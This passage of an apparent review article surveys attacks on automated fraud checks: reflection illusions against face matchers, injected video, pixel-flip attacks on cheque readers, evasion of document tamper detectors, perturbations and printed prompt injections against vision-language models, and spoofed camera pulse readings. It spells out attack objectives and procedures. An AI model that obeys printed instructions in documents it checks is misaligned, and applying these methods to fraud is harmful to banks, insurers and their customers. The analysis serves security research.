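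R is the share of light that the glass reflects, about 9% in this set-up. The reflected face contributes 9% of the light if both faces are equally bright, and about half if it is ten times brighter than the other. The attacker needs no access to the matcher and no adversarial search, so the attack is not an adversarial example in the strict sense.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka filmed the illusion with pictures of 100 people and tested 8,482 frames on five open-source matchers. The table shows how often a frame matched the reflected person, whom the attacker wants to impersonate, and how often it matched a third person who was in neither picture. The two thresholds allow 1% or 5% of comparisons between strangers to match.

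| Matcher | Reflected person, 1% threshold | Third person, 1% threshold | Reflected person, 5% threshold | Third person, 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| AdaFace | 5.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| buffalo_l | 7.3% | 0.0% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| VGG-Face | 2.8% | 0.4% | 6.1% | 20.4% |
| ArcFace | 0.0% | 13.5% | 6.7% | 25.3% |

The paper's headline success rate of 32.75% is for ArcFace at the 5% threshold, and most of the matches it counts are with the wrong person. Such a match wouldn't get an attacker into a particular bank account, but it might open a door where each visitor is compared with a list of staff. Some of these matches may also be accidental, since a face compared with many strangers at such a loose threshold will often match somebody. Fitzsimmons and Czajka don't report how often accidental matches occurred without the illusion.

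Both thresholds are far too loose for a bank. At 1%, a fraudster who tried 100 accounts with their own face could expect to get into one. MagFace's resistance also has a drawback, because it failed to recognise 14.8% of the people when there was no attack.

The illusion was better at hiding the original person. At the 5% threshold, four of the matchers recognised everyone before the attack but recognised the original person in only 56% to 62% of the attacked frames.

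The liveness results are much less convincing. Fitzsimmons and Czajka used photos on a laptop screen instead of filming real people behind the glass. A liveness check should reject a photo on a screen, yet the three algorithms they tested accepted between 90% and 95% of these photos without reflections. With strong reflections, they accepted between 80% and 96%, and two of the three accepted fewer frames than before. The algorithms were therefore already failing without the illusion, and adding it mostly made the fakes slightly easier to catch.

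Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that tests on real people would not change their main conclusions. This is plausible for the matchers, but the liveness results could go either way. A real face would add genuine skin and depth, which might help the attacker, but a liveness check that works properly might detect the reflection. They also did not test cameras that measure depth with structured light.

The four morph detectors missed between 16% and 61% of the attacked frames at a threshold meant to reject 3% of genuine pictures. The worst detector also missed all 100 ordinary digital morphs, so its failure here means little. Two others caught all the ordinary morphs but missed 20% and 50% of the attacked frames, which suggests that a detector trained on digital blending may not recognise optical blending.

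Fitzsimmons and Czajka describe the attack as defeating all three components simultaneously, but they report success rates for each one separately. If a frame has a 7.3% chance of matching the target, an 80% chance of passing the liveness check and a 50% chance of passing the morph detector, and these outcomes are independent, it has a 2.9% chance of passing all three. But an attacker in front of a live camera gets many frames. At the 1% threshold, buffalo_l accepted at least one frame in 27 of the 100 videos, so a system that needs only one accepted frame is much more vulnerable than one that needs several in a row.

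### Why injection changes the problem

Unlike masks and reflections, injected video doesn't have to pass through the system's own camera. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to inject video using software that poses as a camera. The software can either play prepared images or video of the customer, or film the attacker and replace their face with the customer's in real time.

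Injection makes digital perturbations usable again, as long as they survive compression and resizing. The attacker's task is also easier than with a worn adversarial object, which has to make a live face match someone else's. A good face swap already looks like the customer, so the perturbation only has to lower the "fake" score without preventing the face from matching the customer's.

Prompts protect less against live face-swapping than against a recording, because when the system asks for a head turn, the attacker can turn their own head and the software copies the movement. A depth or infrared camera could make injection harder, because the attacker would also have to supply matching depth or infrared data, but a check that runs on a web page usually receives only ordinary video.

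A liveness check that performs very well against masks may still accept an injected video, because the video has no moiré, paper texture or mask edge to detect. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues, who work for the identity-verification company Verigram, add a separate check on the source of the video. Their model uses the camera's responses when the web page requests different settings, rather than the picture itself. On data from 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, it had an AUC above 90%. The method can work however realistic the fake is, but it covers only software that poses as a camera, not video that an attacker inserts at a later stage.

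### Training one detector for physical and digital attacks

A fraudster can use either a mask or an injected deepfake, so some researchers now train a single detector on both. Liu and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose, with 697,347 videos of 2,875 people. It includes 14 kinds of physical attack and 40 kinds of digital attack, 16 of them adversarial.

Several groups have tested such detectors on UniAttackData, a smaller collection in which about half of the digital fakes are adversarial. The table gives the average of each detector's two error rates, first on the kinds of attack it was trained on, and then when it was trained only on digital attacks and tested on physical ones, or the reverse. The table includes the detector from *Mixture-of-Attack-Experts with Class Regularization for Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

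| Detector | Familiar attacks | Unseen category |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard image network | 1.4% | 34.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.4% | 15.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| Gallin-Martel and colleagues, without simulated fakes | 2.5% | 16.6% |
| Gallin-Martel and colleagues, with simulated fakes | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Gallin-Martel and colleagues reduced the error to 0.6% by altering genuine faces during training and labelling them as fakes. They changed the colours to imitate prints, added moiré to imitate screens, and distorted the geometry to imitate face swaps. The "unseen" attacks were therefore not entirely new to the detector. The researchers also chose which fakes to simulate based on which category was missing from the training data, and a bank cannot know in advance which attacks its own training data will lack. When they trained the detector on three collections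 of ordinary physical attacks and tested it on a fourth, its average error was 9.7%.

Results on the larger collection are worse. Liu and colleagues' detector had an average error of 7.3% on familiar attacks and 14.3% on new attack methods within familiar categories. When they trained it on flat physical fakes, edited faces and adversarial faces, then tested it on three-dimensional masks and fully generated faces, the error rose to 25.7%. Eight other detectors had errors between 30% and 72% on the same test.

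A low error in a competition can also depend heavily on small choices in training. *Paired-Sampling Contrastive Framework for Joint Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (Balykin, Polevoda and colleagues, 2025) reports an average error of 2.10% on the hidden test of a 2025 competition. The organisers supplied 21,528 fakes for training but only 839 genuine images. Balykin and colleagues, who work for the vendor ID R&D, kept only fakes that closely resembled one of the genuine faces. This removed every physical attack and left a set in which 93% of the fakes were adversarial. The error on a separate validation set was 1.1% with a similarity cut-off of 0.90, but 7.7% with a cut-off of 0.89 and 5.9% with 0.91. These large differences suggest that luck played some part in the result.

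Detectors can sometimes recognise adversarial faces without training on any. When Liu and colleagues left them out of training on UniAttackData, their detector's error rose only from 0.3% to 1.3%, but ResNet-50's rose from 1.4% to 25.9%. Gallin-Martel and colleagues did not simulate adversarial faces because they knew of no reliable way to do it. Even so, their detector's average error was only 0.8% when all the digital attacks were unseen, so it accepted at most 1.6% of them. If half of those fakes were adversarial, it accepted at most about 3% of the adversarial ones.

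However, these adversarial faces came from fixed collections, and nobody had optimised them against the tested detectors. The low error rates show that a detector can learn to recognise the traces that known attack methods leave in an image, but not that it would withstand an attack optimised against it.

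## Can altered documents, cheques and claim photographs pass automated checks?

Two kinds of model may examine a picture of a cheque, receipt or identity card that a customer uploads. A text reader extracts details such as a name, date or amount, and a tamper detector checks whether someone has edited or fabricated the picture. If the document passes the tamper check, a simple system acts on whatever text the reader returned.

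A forger who changes $401 to $701 on a receipt has to worry about the tamper detector, because the edit may leave a seam or a mismatched font. Someone who attacks the reader can leave the amount alone. They look for a small perturbation δ such that

r(x + δ) = $701, although a person still sees $401

where r(x) is the text that the reader returns. There are no pasted digits for a tamper detector to find. It might still react to the perturbation itself, but the main studies of attacks on readers did not include a tamper detector, so it is unclear how often that would happen.

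### Misreading a cheque

Software that reads text often starts by converting the picture to pure black and white, which ought to make attacks harder. An attacker can spread thousands of tiny changes across a colour photograph, but the conversion erases any change too small to flip a pixel between black and white. A flipped pixel in the middle of a white area is also easy to see.

Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, designed an attack called SCAR for such images. It needs the model's confidence scores but not its weights. If F(x) is the reader's confidence in the correct text, a simplified version works like this:

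1. Take the pixels on the edges of the writing, where black meets white.
2. For each one, measure the gain: F(x) − F(x with that pixel flipped).
3. Flip the pixel with the largest gain.
4. Repeat until the reader returns different text or the number of flips reaches a limit.

Flipping an edge pixel makes a pen stroke slightly rougher instead of leaving a stray dot. To save queries, SCAR first tries the neighbours of the last flipped pixel and the pixels that had a large gain in the previous round, because good candidates tend to cluster. Balkanski and colleagues limited the number of flipped pixels to a fifth of the average number of ink pixels per character.

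A version of the attack without the edge rule made a neural network misread 80% of handwritten digits by flipping at most 7 of each image's 784 pixels. Balkanski and colleagues also attacked Tesseract, a popular open-source text reader, with 100 printed four-letter words. They counted an attack as successful only if Tesseract returned a different English word. Flipping one pixel was enough for about half of the words, but it had to be the right pixel. In the word "idle", most flips made Tesseract more confident of the correct answer, so random specks of dirt would rarely cause such a misreading.

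Cheque software is harder to fool because it uses separate models to read the amount in figures and in words. It flags the cheque if the amounts differ or if either model has low confidence. An attacker therefore has to make both models read the same wrong amount. A change that is easy in figures may be hard in words, because 1 looks more like 7 than "one" looks like "seven".

Balkanski and colleagues first lowered both models' confidence in the true amount. They then chose the wrong amount a with the highest value of

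min(F_figures(a), F_words(a))

and pushed both models towards it. Taking the minimum avoids amounts that only one of the models considers likely.

They tested the attack on software licensed from companies that supply most of the major US banks, and it succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques (17.1%). In one example, both models read a cheque for $401 as $701 with at least 80% confidence. The most convincing attacks flipped an average of about 12 pixels in the figures and 15 in the words, on images 1,000 pixels wide. (Balkanski and colleagues put the share of high-confidence successes at 76.5%, but no whole number of cheques out of 19 gives that percentage.)

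Reading the amount twice probably explains much of the difference between 17% and the success rate of nearly 100% on single digits, although the models and images also differed. Even 17% overstates a fraudster's chances, because Balkanski and colleagues counted any matching misreading, including any that lowered the amount. The high-confidence attacks also took an average of more than 10,000 queries per cheque, each returning confidence scores. A bank's app is unlikely to allow that, so a fraudster would need a copy of the software or a good surrogate, and Balkanski and colleagues did not test whether attacks on one cheque reader work on another. They also did not print the altered cheques, but they note that an attacker could inject the image file instead of photographing paper.

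Black-and-white images are not inherently easy to attack. Balkanski and colleagues prove that, for images with d pixels and m classes, there is a simple linear classifier for which every class contains at least one image that keeps its label after

d/4 − ½√(2d ln m)

flips. With 784 pixels and ten classes, that is about 166 flips, compared with the seven that usually sufficed against the neural network. But the proof covers only the most robust image in each class, and it does not require the classifier to be any good at reading digits.

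### Scans that support an insurance claim

A payment can also depend on how a model classifies a genuine medical image. In 2018, researchers attacked three classifiers that looked for disease in chest X-rays and in photographs of the retina and skin. Both white-box and black-box attacks were highly successful. The researchers argued that medicine might be unusually exposed because so much money depends on a diagnosis. A clinic that earns more from a treatment has a reason to make a borderline scan look like a clear case, and it can do so by manipulating the image if the insurer uses a model to approve treatments. In 2019, the researchers added that some providers already choose billing codes that pay more than the treatment justifies, so manipulating an image would extend a familiar practice.

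A dishonest clinic could have reason to perturb a scan even though easier frauds exist, such as sending another patient's scan or billing for an appointment that never took place. A borrowed scan may not match the patient's earlier ones, and an insurer can search its files for duplicates. But a perturbed scan still shows the right patient, and a doctor who reviews it sees nothing unusual. The clinic can also blame the model for the error.

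This reply is stronger for scans than for most other claims. A hospital produces its own images and sends many of them to the same insurer, so it could reuse an attack that worked. A driver claiming for one dented car has little reason to build a surrogate model, because they could submit a photograph of a worse dent instead. The 2018 experiments tested attacks on diagnostic classifiers, not on an insurer's payment system, so they show a weakness and a plausible motive but don't demonstrate that the fraud would work.

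### What gives an edited document away

Document tamper detectors often look for parts of a picture that were processed differently. JPEG compression, for example, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds the frequencies within each block. If a forger pastes in a digit from another file, its block grid may not line up with the rest of the page, and its frequencies may be rounded by a different amount. Other detectors compare the noise that a camera leaves across the picture or look for blurred edges where an editing tool has blended two areas.

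Edits leave less evidence in documents than in ordinary photographs. *ADCD-Net* (2025) explains that an edit can blend into the uniform background and regular pattern of text, which makes it hard for detectors designed for photographs to find. An edited digit may also cover only a tiny part of a page that has little colour or texture.

Errors in generated text can also reveal a forgery, at least in some scripts. Das and colleagues asked image generators to fill in 200 fields on identity cards. The characters were correct in 98% of the English fields, 12% of the Chinese fields and 6% of the Bengali fields. Such errors are a useful clue for now, but will probably become less useful as generators improve.

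Detectors can do extremely well on the kinds of forgery they were trained to detect. Das and colleagues cite one, trained on small patches of real Spanish identity cards, that made no errors on an unfamiliar collection of printed and on-screen copies. Results on other unfamiliar documents are much worse, with equal error rates of 11.34% and 21.87% in two competitions that tested detectors across datasets.

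In a 2025 contest on digitally edited cards, with 26 teams, two established photo-forgery detectors did worse on swapped faces than on edited text. The average of their two error rates was about 24% to 31% on text and 37% to 58% on faces, while guessing would give 50%. The face-swapping tools smooth the border of the new face, which removes the seam these detectors rely on. No team could reliably locate small text edits that a forger had blended carefully into the background.

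Das and colleagues also tested nine models on their own set of 560 pictures of 140 forged cards and 136 pictures of genuine documents. They generated the forgeries with AI, printed them on plastic and photographed them with four devices. The images and card designs were new to all nine models. The table includes five of the models.

| Model | Fakes accepted at the default threshold | Genuine documents rejected at the default threshold | Genuine documents rejected when 1% of fakes pass |
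|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37% | 6% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 18% | 73% |
| DINOv2, a general image model trained further on forged cards | 27% | 38% | 97% |
| Sunlight, from the 2025 contest | 25% | 62% | 94% |
| EdgeDoc, from the 2025 contest | 31% | 76% | 98% |

The two general vision-language models separated real from fake better than the specialised detectors. This may be because the contest detectors had learned to find digital edits, whereas these fakes were printed cards. But none of the models could have run a strict check alone, since a threshold that let through only 1% of the fakes would have rejected at least 73% of genuine documents. The successors to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 may do better.

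One reason for the poor results is a lack of realistic training data. Privacy law restricts the sharing of identity documents, so almost all public collections contain mock-ups. Das and colleagues compare nine collections or families of collections, and only one includes material from real cards. The 2026 paper *Efficient Document Tampering Localization with Multi-Level Discrepancy Features and Unified DCT-Quantization Embedding* finds that progress on synthetic tests often carries over poorly to forgeries made by people.

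Real forgeries get past deployed detectors. Das and colleagues describe a study in which a model trained on US cards sorted 20,448 real Canadian cards into groups of similar images. The groups revealed 276 forgeries, 222 of which existing detectors had missed. These were physical forgeries, and there is no sign that anyone had optimised a perturbation to hide them.

### Hiding an edit from the detector

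Many tamper detectors score every pixel separately and mark the area that they classify as edited. If mᵢ is the margin for pixel i, an attacker who wants to hide an edit can

minimise the average of mᵢ(x + δ) over the edited pixels, with |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every value j

A detector that marks edited pixels is harder to fool than one that gives a single answer for the whole picture. If it still marks a few edited pixels, or begins to mark genuine ones, a cautious operator may send the document to a person for review.

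Shao, Qian and colleagues (2024) describe *Delving into Adversarial Robustness on Document Tampering Localization* as the first study of adversarial attacks on documents. They found most existing detectors vulnerable. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2025) give detailed results for receipts in *Towards Better Robustness Against Natural Corruptions in Document Tampering Localization*. They used 360 receipts in which a neural network had replaced some of the words, with touch-ups in Photoshop where the result looked poor. The table shows the detector's F1 score for finding the edited pixels, where 100 is perfect.

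| What happened to the edited receipt | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.2 |
| Saved as a JPEG at quality 95 | 56.9 |
| Saved as a JPEG at quality 75 | 4.3 |
| Sent through the messaging app WeChat | 46.9 |
| One gradient step | 21.9 |
| Projected gradient descent | 14.6 |
| Auto-PGD, a stronger version | 4.7 |

The most effective attack weakened the detector no more than saving the receipt at an ordinary JPEG setting did. The detector evidently relied on compression traces that recompression erases. Anyone who edited a receipt and sent it through a messaging app could have weakened the detector by accident.

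An operator can fix much of this because it knows how its own system compresses uploads. When Shao, Huang and colleagues trained the detector on receipts saved at quality 75, its F1 score on such receipts rose to 85.4, but its score on untouched files fell to 78.0. Optimised attacks are harder to defend against. The best hardened detector in the study scored 83.5 against projected gradient descent but only 53.2 against Auto-PGD.

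These results do not show how many forged receipts would be accepted. The F1 score measures whether the detector finds the right pixels, and a detector that marks the wrong part of a forged receipt may still alert someone. Shao, Huang and colleagues do not state the size of the perturbations, so it is hard to judge whether a person would notice them. The rate of false alarms is also unknown because the receipt collection contains no genuine receipts, as Qu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *TextShield-R1*.

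Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on identity cards. The forgeries that Das and colleagues describe are prints, screen copies, edits and generated cards, not images with perturbations optimised against the detector. Many card detectors use the same kinds of trace as receipt detectors, so they are probably vulnerable too. Checks that compare two fields, such as the printed date of birth and the one in the machine-readable code, should be harder to fool, because a perturbation that hides the seam of an edit does not make the dates match. But these checks depend on a text reader, which an attacker could also target.

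If a claim photograph of a dented car is entirely AI-generated, the insurer needs a detector of synthetic images, which attacks such as those in RAID target. If someone added the dent to a real photograph, the insurer needs a detector of local edits. *Transferable Adversarial Attack on Image Tampering Localization* (2023) developed attacks on this second kind of detector, since most earlier attacks had targeted models that give one answer for the whole picture. According to *Active Adversarial Noise Suppression for Image Forgery Localization* (2025), leading detectors of local edits remain highly susceptible to existing attacks.

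*ForensicsSAM* (2025) reports that four attack methods lowered the average F1 score of one photo-forgery detector, AutoSAM, by 38 to 40 points out of 100. A detector designed to resist attack lost 10 to 12 points. The tests used general collections of forged photographs, so they are weak evidence about the particular checks that insurers run. An insurer could make attacks harder by asking for photographs of the same damage from several angles, since a false dent would have to look right and go undetected in every picture.

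### When a vision-language model does the checking

A vision-language model can read a document, look for signs of editing and compare the fields with one another in response to a written question. If it replaces a separate reader and tamper detector, an attacker who controls its answers may be able to change both the amount it reports and its verdict on tampering.

Older general models were poor at finding edited text even without an attack. Qu and colleagues asked models to sort pictures of documents, signs and cards into real, edited and fully generated. GPT-4o, released in 2024, got 51.7% right. About half of the pictures in the whole collection are real, so if the test set has the same mix, always answering "real" would score almost as well. The model that Qu and colleagues trained for the task got 88.1% right, but only 72.9% on pictures from unfamiliar sources. They did not test adversarial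 examples.

#### Perturbations that act through the image encoder

A vision-language model usually divides a picture into patches, and its image encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. The language part takes these numbers along with the question and produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A white-box attacker can follow the gradient from the answer all the way back to the pixels. For a question q and a desired answer with tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_T, the attacker can

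minimise −Σₜ ln P(yₜ | x + δ, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

An ordinary detector gives one of only two answers, but this search can target any text, such as a different amount or the word "genuine". However, the answer also depends on q, which the operator writes and may keep secret from the attacker.

Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*, tested this on 1,000 real invoices, each with five questions. They attacked two fairly small models, Pix2Struct and Donut, which answer questions about a document without a separate text reader. They knew the models' weights and the exact questions, and they rebuilt the models' resizing steps in differentiable form. They then saved each altered invoice as a file and tested it on the unmodified model.

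The standard objective stalled on Donut, so Pintore and colleagues used the model's raw scores instead of its probabilities:

minimise (1/T) × Σₜ [highest score of any token at position t − score of yₜ]

A term falls to zero once the desired token has the highest score, so the search can then be directed at the tokens that are still wrong. Carlini and Wagner had found a similar advantage in using raw scores for image classifiers.

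The table shows how often the model answered one question exactly as the attacker wanted. The patch was a square in the bottom right corner, with sides 15% as long as the page's shorter side.

| Model | Whole page altered | Only the corner patch altered |
|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct | Nearly 100% | Almost 100% |
| Donut | Just under 80% | Under 20% |

The answers to the other questions mostly stayed the same. For Pix2Struct, the whole-page attack changed each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. For Donut, it needed changes of up to 32 levels. Perturbations with that limit visibly damaged photographs in RAID, and noise may be even easier to see on white paper. The patch, which allowed changes of up to 96 levels, was visible, but a person might mistake it for part of a stamp or logo.

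Changing several answers at once was much harder. The attack's success rate against Donut fell almost to zero when the attacker tried to control just two answers, while the rate against Pix2Struct declined more gradually. Attackers face a similar difficulty with cheques. If a system extracts both the total and the amount for each item, and checks that they add up, the attacker has to change several answers and keep them consistent.

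Pintore and colleagues argue that software agents that pay invoices automatically could turn such errors directly into losses, but their experiment did not test this. The models answered general questions about invoices and did not check for fraud. The attack aimed to make them give answers such as "No Answer" and "Try later", not false amounts, although the method should work for other text. The researchers also left transfer to other models for future work, so the results give little evidence about whether an attacker could succeed without knowing which model a company uses.

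#### Text that the model takes as an instruction

A vision-language model can also be attacked without gradients, because it may treat text in a picture as an instruction from its operator. A forger could print a line on an invoice telling the model to approve it. The model can't simply ignore the text, because it has to read the invoice to check it. Unlike a pixel perturbation, though, the printed line is evidence of fraud that anyone looking at the document can read.

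Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, tested how often four models obeyed harmful requests shown as black text on a white picture. They used 1,000 requests and 12 text sizes, and instructed the models to follow the text in each picture. The table gives the share of requests each model carried out.

| Model | 6-pixel text | Most effective text size | Heavily blurred text | Same request typed |
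|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 21.6% | 0.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.9% | 48.2% | 25.2% | 48.9% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 15.0% | 75.5% | 26.7% | 85.0% |

Success depended mainly on whether the model could read the text. The success rate rose sharply as text size increased from 6 to 10 pixels, then levelled off. Halving the contrast had little effect, so the text does not have to stand out to work. Rotating the picture by 30 degrees roughly halved the success rate for three of the models but made no difference for GPT-4o.

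These percentages are a poor estimate of how often the attack would work in a fraud check. Balakrishnan and colleagues told the models to obey the picture, which makes the attack easier. But their requests were harmful, and models often refuse such requests, although the three commercial models ran with their external guardrails off. A line stating that an invoice is genuine contains nothing harmful to refuse. The large differences between models are probably more informative than the exact rates, because they suggest that a company's choice of model matters a great deal.

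In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed the helpful instruction and put printed text on ordinary objects such as signs and bags, without knowing what the user would ask the model. They first tested which phrases models recognised and acted on, then searched for places in the scene where the model was likely to notice them. Models were more likely to follow text that addressed them by their assigned name.

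Across ten models in simulation, the attack succeeded 70% to 98% of the time. On a real ground vehicle with a camera, it succeeded more than 80% of the time, despite motion blur and changes in distance, lighting and text angle. Printed instructions therefore seem to remain effective when captured by a camera much more reliably than most pixel perturbations do, which matters for identity cards that a customer must hold up to a phone.

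Ling and colleagues tested question answering, planning and navigation, not fraud checks. A robot looking for directions has good reason to act on a sign, but an operator can tell a document checker to treat everything on the page as evidence rather than instructions. Neither study tested that warning on a forged document, so we don't know how much it would help against a printed instruction.

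## Can machines that look for lying be fooled?

People can tell whether someone is lying with about 54% accuracy, barely better than the 50% they would get by guessing (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *SVC 2025*). An automated lie detector could in principle do better by tracking small movements, shifts of gaze or changes in the voice that people overlook. Whether anyone can fool such a detector matters only if it works, and most of the evidence suggests that it barely does.

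### How well lie detectors work

Researchers train lie detectors on recordings of people they believe are lying or telling the truth. One popular collection contains 121 clips of courtroom testimony. Its labels are based on trial outcomes, so a wrongful conviction could lead to an honest denial being labelled a lie. In two laboratory collections, volunteers described pictures or people they knew, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not, and had little to lose if nobody believed them.

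Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection*, trained detectors on some of these collections and tested them on others. The best combination of inputs and training method got 59.7% right on average, which is probably a little too high an estimate because it is the best of many results. Training and testing on the same collection hardly helped with the laboratory recordings, where the best detectors got 59.4% and 57.6% right, but the best detector for the courtroom clips got 75.8% right.

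Accuracy also varied widely around the averages. When Guo and colleagues trained detectors on several collections using a single type of input, accuracy on a collection not used in training ranged from 41.6% to 69.2%. One of the test collections, from a television game show, had only 101 usable clips. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% on a test of that size 95% of the time, so some of this variation is probably luck.

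A 2025 contest on the same problem attracted 21 teams. The winner got 62.4% of clips right and the runner-up 60.4%. Lin and colleagues do not say which recordings they used in the final stage, so it is unclear how well a program that always gave the same answer would have done.

General-purpose models have not done better from video alone. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave clips to two vision-language models, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2-VL, without training them for the task. Both got between 50% and 52% right. LLaVA-NeXT-Video described one woman as using "minimal hand gestures" when human annotators had recorded complex hand movements. Part of the problem is that these models receive few frames. Qwen2-VL's developers trained it on video sampled at two frames per second, so a facial movement shorter than half a second can fall between frames.

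Transcripts gave better results, at least for the courtroom statements. GPT-4o correctly classified 79.6% of these when given a few labelled examples, but only 55.7% of those in one of the laboratory collections. The courtroom collection includes famous trials, such as that of Jodi Arias, so a language model's training data may include some of the verdicts. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

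### The case for progress

*GenLie* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers the best argument that lie detectors are improving. Its detector classified 93.4% of the courtroom clips correctly. The paper also tests it on two much larger collections of recordings in Chinese. The table compares the detector's accuracy with that of a program that always gives the more common answer.

| Recordings | Clips | GenLie's accuracy | Always the same answer | GenLie's AUC |
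|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtroom testimony | 121 | 93.4% | 50.4% | 99.0% |
| MDPE, low-stakes recordings | 4,632 | 63.0% | 60.0% | 59.9% |
| SEUMLD, high-stakes conversations | 3,224 | 64.2% | 65.5% | 59.2% |

On the larger collections, GenLie is hardly more accurate than a program that labels every clip truthful. Its results on MDPE imply that it caught about 30% of the lies and wrongly flagged about 15% of the truthful clips. A liar would therefore pass about 70% of the time without trying to fool it.

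The courtroom result is probably due in large part to how researchers use that collection. Zhang and colleagues tested a model on each clip after training it on the other 120. The clips show only 56 speakers, so the training data often included the person in the test clip. If someone lied in all of their clips, a model could get the right answer by recognising their face. Four older detectors also scored at least 90% on the courtroom clips, but none had an AUC above 59% on either of the larger collections.

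Zhang and colleagues tried to stop their model from learning who was speaking. They attached a second network that tries to name the speaker from the model's internal summary of the video, and then trained the model to

minimise L_lie − 0.1 × L_speaker + 0.1 × L_triplet

L_lie is the model's error in separating lies from truth. L_speaker is the second network's error in naming the speaker, and the minus sign trains the model to increase that error. L_triplet brings the summaries of clips with the same label closer together and pushes those with different labels apart. Removing the speaker term lowered the AUC on SEUMLD from 59.2% to 53.6%, so much of what the model learned without it was probably about individual people rather than lying.

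Their results also count against the popular theory that brief, involuntary expressions reveal a lie. Choosing the frames with the most of these "micro-expressions" gave an AUC of 54.5% on MDPE, compared with 59.9% for evenly spaced frames.

### A virtual border guard and a new polygraph

Governments have been interested in such systems despite the weak evidence for them. iBorderCtrl, an EU research project with about €4.5 million in funding, ran a voluntary pilot in 2019. Before a trip, travellers used their own computers to answer questions from an animated police officer. Software analysed the webcam video for "micro gestures" in the face, gaze and posture, and gave a border guard a score out of 100.

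The project's researchers claimed 75% accuracy, according to The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers*. They had tested 32 people, with fewer women than men and fewer Asian or Arabic participants than white Europeans. If that means the system was right about 24 of the 32, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 57% to 88%.

A reporter for The Intercept tried the system and answered all 16 questions honestly. The system classified four of her answers as false and gave her a score of 48. A Hungarian officer told her that the result required further checks, but nobody carried them out.

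One traveller's result cannot establish an error rate, but the detector's four errors in the reporter's 16 answers are consistent with the claimed accuracy of 75% per answer, which would produce four errors on average. That accuracy would be inadequate at a border because, if errors were independent, only about 1% of honest travellers would get through 16 questions without a false accusation (0.75¹⁶ ≈ 0.01).

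The US Department of Defense is seeking money for a different kind of system. *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that the agency in charge of federal background checks had requested $30.3 million over five years to modernise the polygraph with automated scoring and sensors that do not touch the body. The agency wants to use the results to vet staff and find insider threats. Congress had not yet approved the request. In 2023, the department had chosen two companies to build prototypes. One prototype measures heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, and the other tracks head movement, skin temperature and facial pore activity.

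Declassified slides and earlier statements described the agency's plans for AI tools that would analyse text, voices and faces to estimate trustworthiness. On 30 September, when asked about criticism of these plans, the agency played some of them down. It said its current research involved no generative AI, language models, facial coding, micro-expressions or voice analysis, Sternstein (2026) reported in October in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* The agency left open using such methods later, and did not address other models in the slides that scan language for signs of deception. Its list of exclusions also does not cover measuring a pulse by camera.

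### How a camera measures a pulse

Each heartbeat changes the amount of blood under the skin. Blood absorbs some light, so the skin's colour changes very slightly in time with the heart. People can't see the change, but a computer can detect it by averaging the face's colour in each video frame, which removes much of the noise in individual pixels.

Movement and changes in lighting also alter the average colour, usually by much more than the pulse does. A standard method called CHROM separates them by combining the three colour channels. Harraq (2026), in *Pulse or Provenance?*, gives the formula:

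X = 3R − 2G

Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B

pulse = X − αY, where α = σ(X)/σ(Y)

R, G and B are the average red, green and blue values in a frame, each divided by its average over the whole clip. σ measures how much X or Y varies over time.

If the light dims by 1%, all three channels fall by 1%, and so do X and Y. When most of the variation comes from the lighting, α is close to 1 and the two changes cancel in the subtraction. A heartbeat affects green more than the other colours. If green alone falls by 0.1%, X rises by 0.2% and Y falls by 0.1%, so the subtraction adds the two changes together. The software then looks for the strongest frequency in the result. A peak at 1.2 cycles per second, for example, means a heart rate of 72 beats per minute.

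A pulse reading is at most indirect evidence of honesty. Anyone who uses it to detect lies has to assume that lying changes the heart rate, and that fear of being disbelieved does not change it in the same way.

### Giving the camera a false pulse

Speth, Vance and colleagues (2021), in *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection*, attacked a neural network called RPNet that estimates the pulse from video. The same research group had also built a collection of recordings for studying deception and remote pulse measurement, and used 11 people from it for the first tests. The attacker knew RPNet's weights and chose a smooth wave w with the desired heart rate. The search was then to

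minimise the difference between f(x + δ) and w, with |δᵢ| ≤ 1 for every i

Here f(x + δ) is the pulse that RPNet reads from the altered video, and the limit of 1 is a single brightness level out of 255. Speth and colleagues tried 12 target rates between 20 and 240 beats per minute, and the readings matched them almost perfectly. The pulse appears in video as a tiny change in colour, so an invisible change can replace it.

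They then restricted the attack to changes a lamp could make. The colour had to change uniformly across the frame, light could only be added, and the attacker could not know the person's real pulse. The reading was still closer to the attacker's target than to the real heart rate 92.9% of the time.

A real lamp was less reliable. Speth and colleagues placed a small coloured LED outside the camera's view, just below the chins of four people, and made it flicker at 40, 120, 200 or 300 beats per minute. They had worked out the colours from RPNet, but also tested the light on CHROM and another fixed formula, POS. They also shone it on a 3D-printed face mask, which has no pulse.

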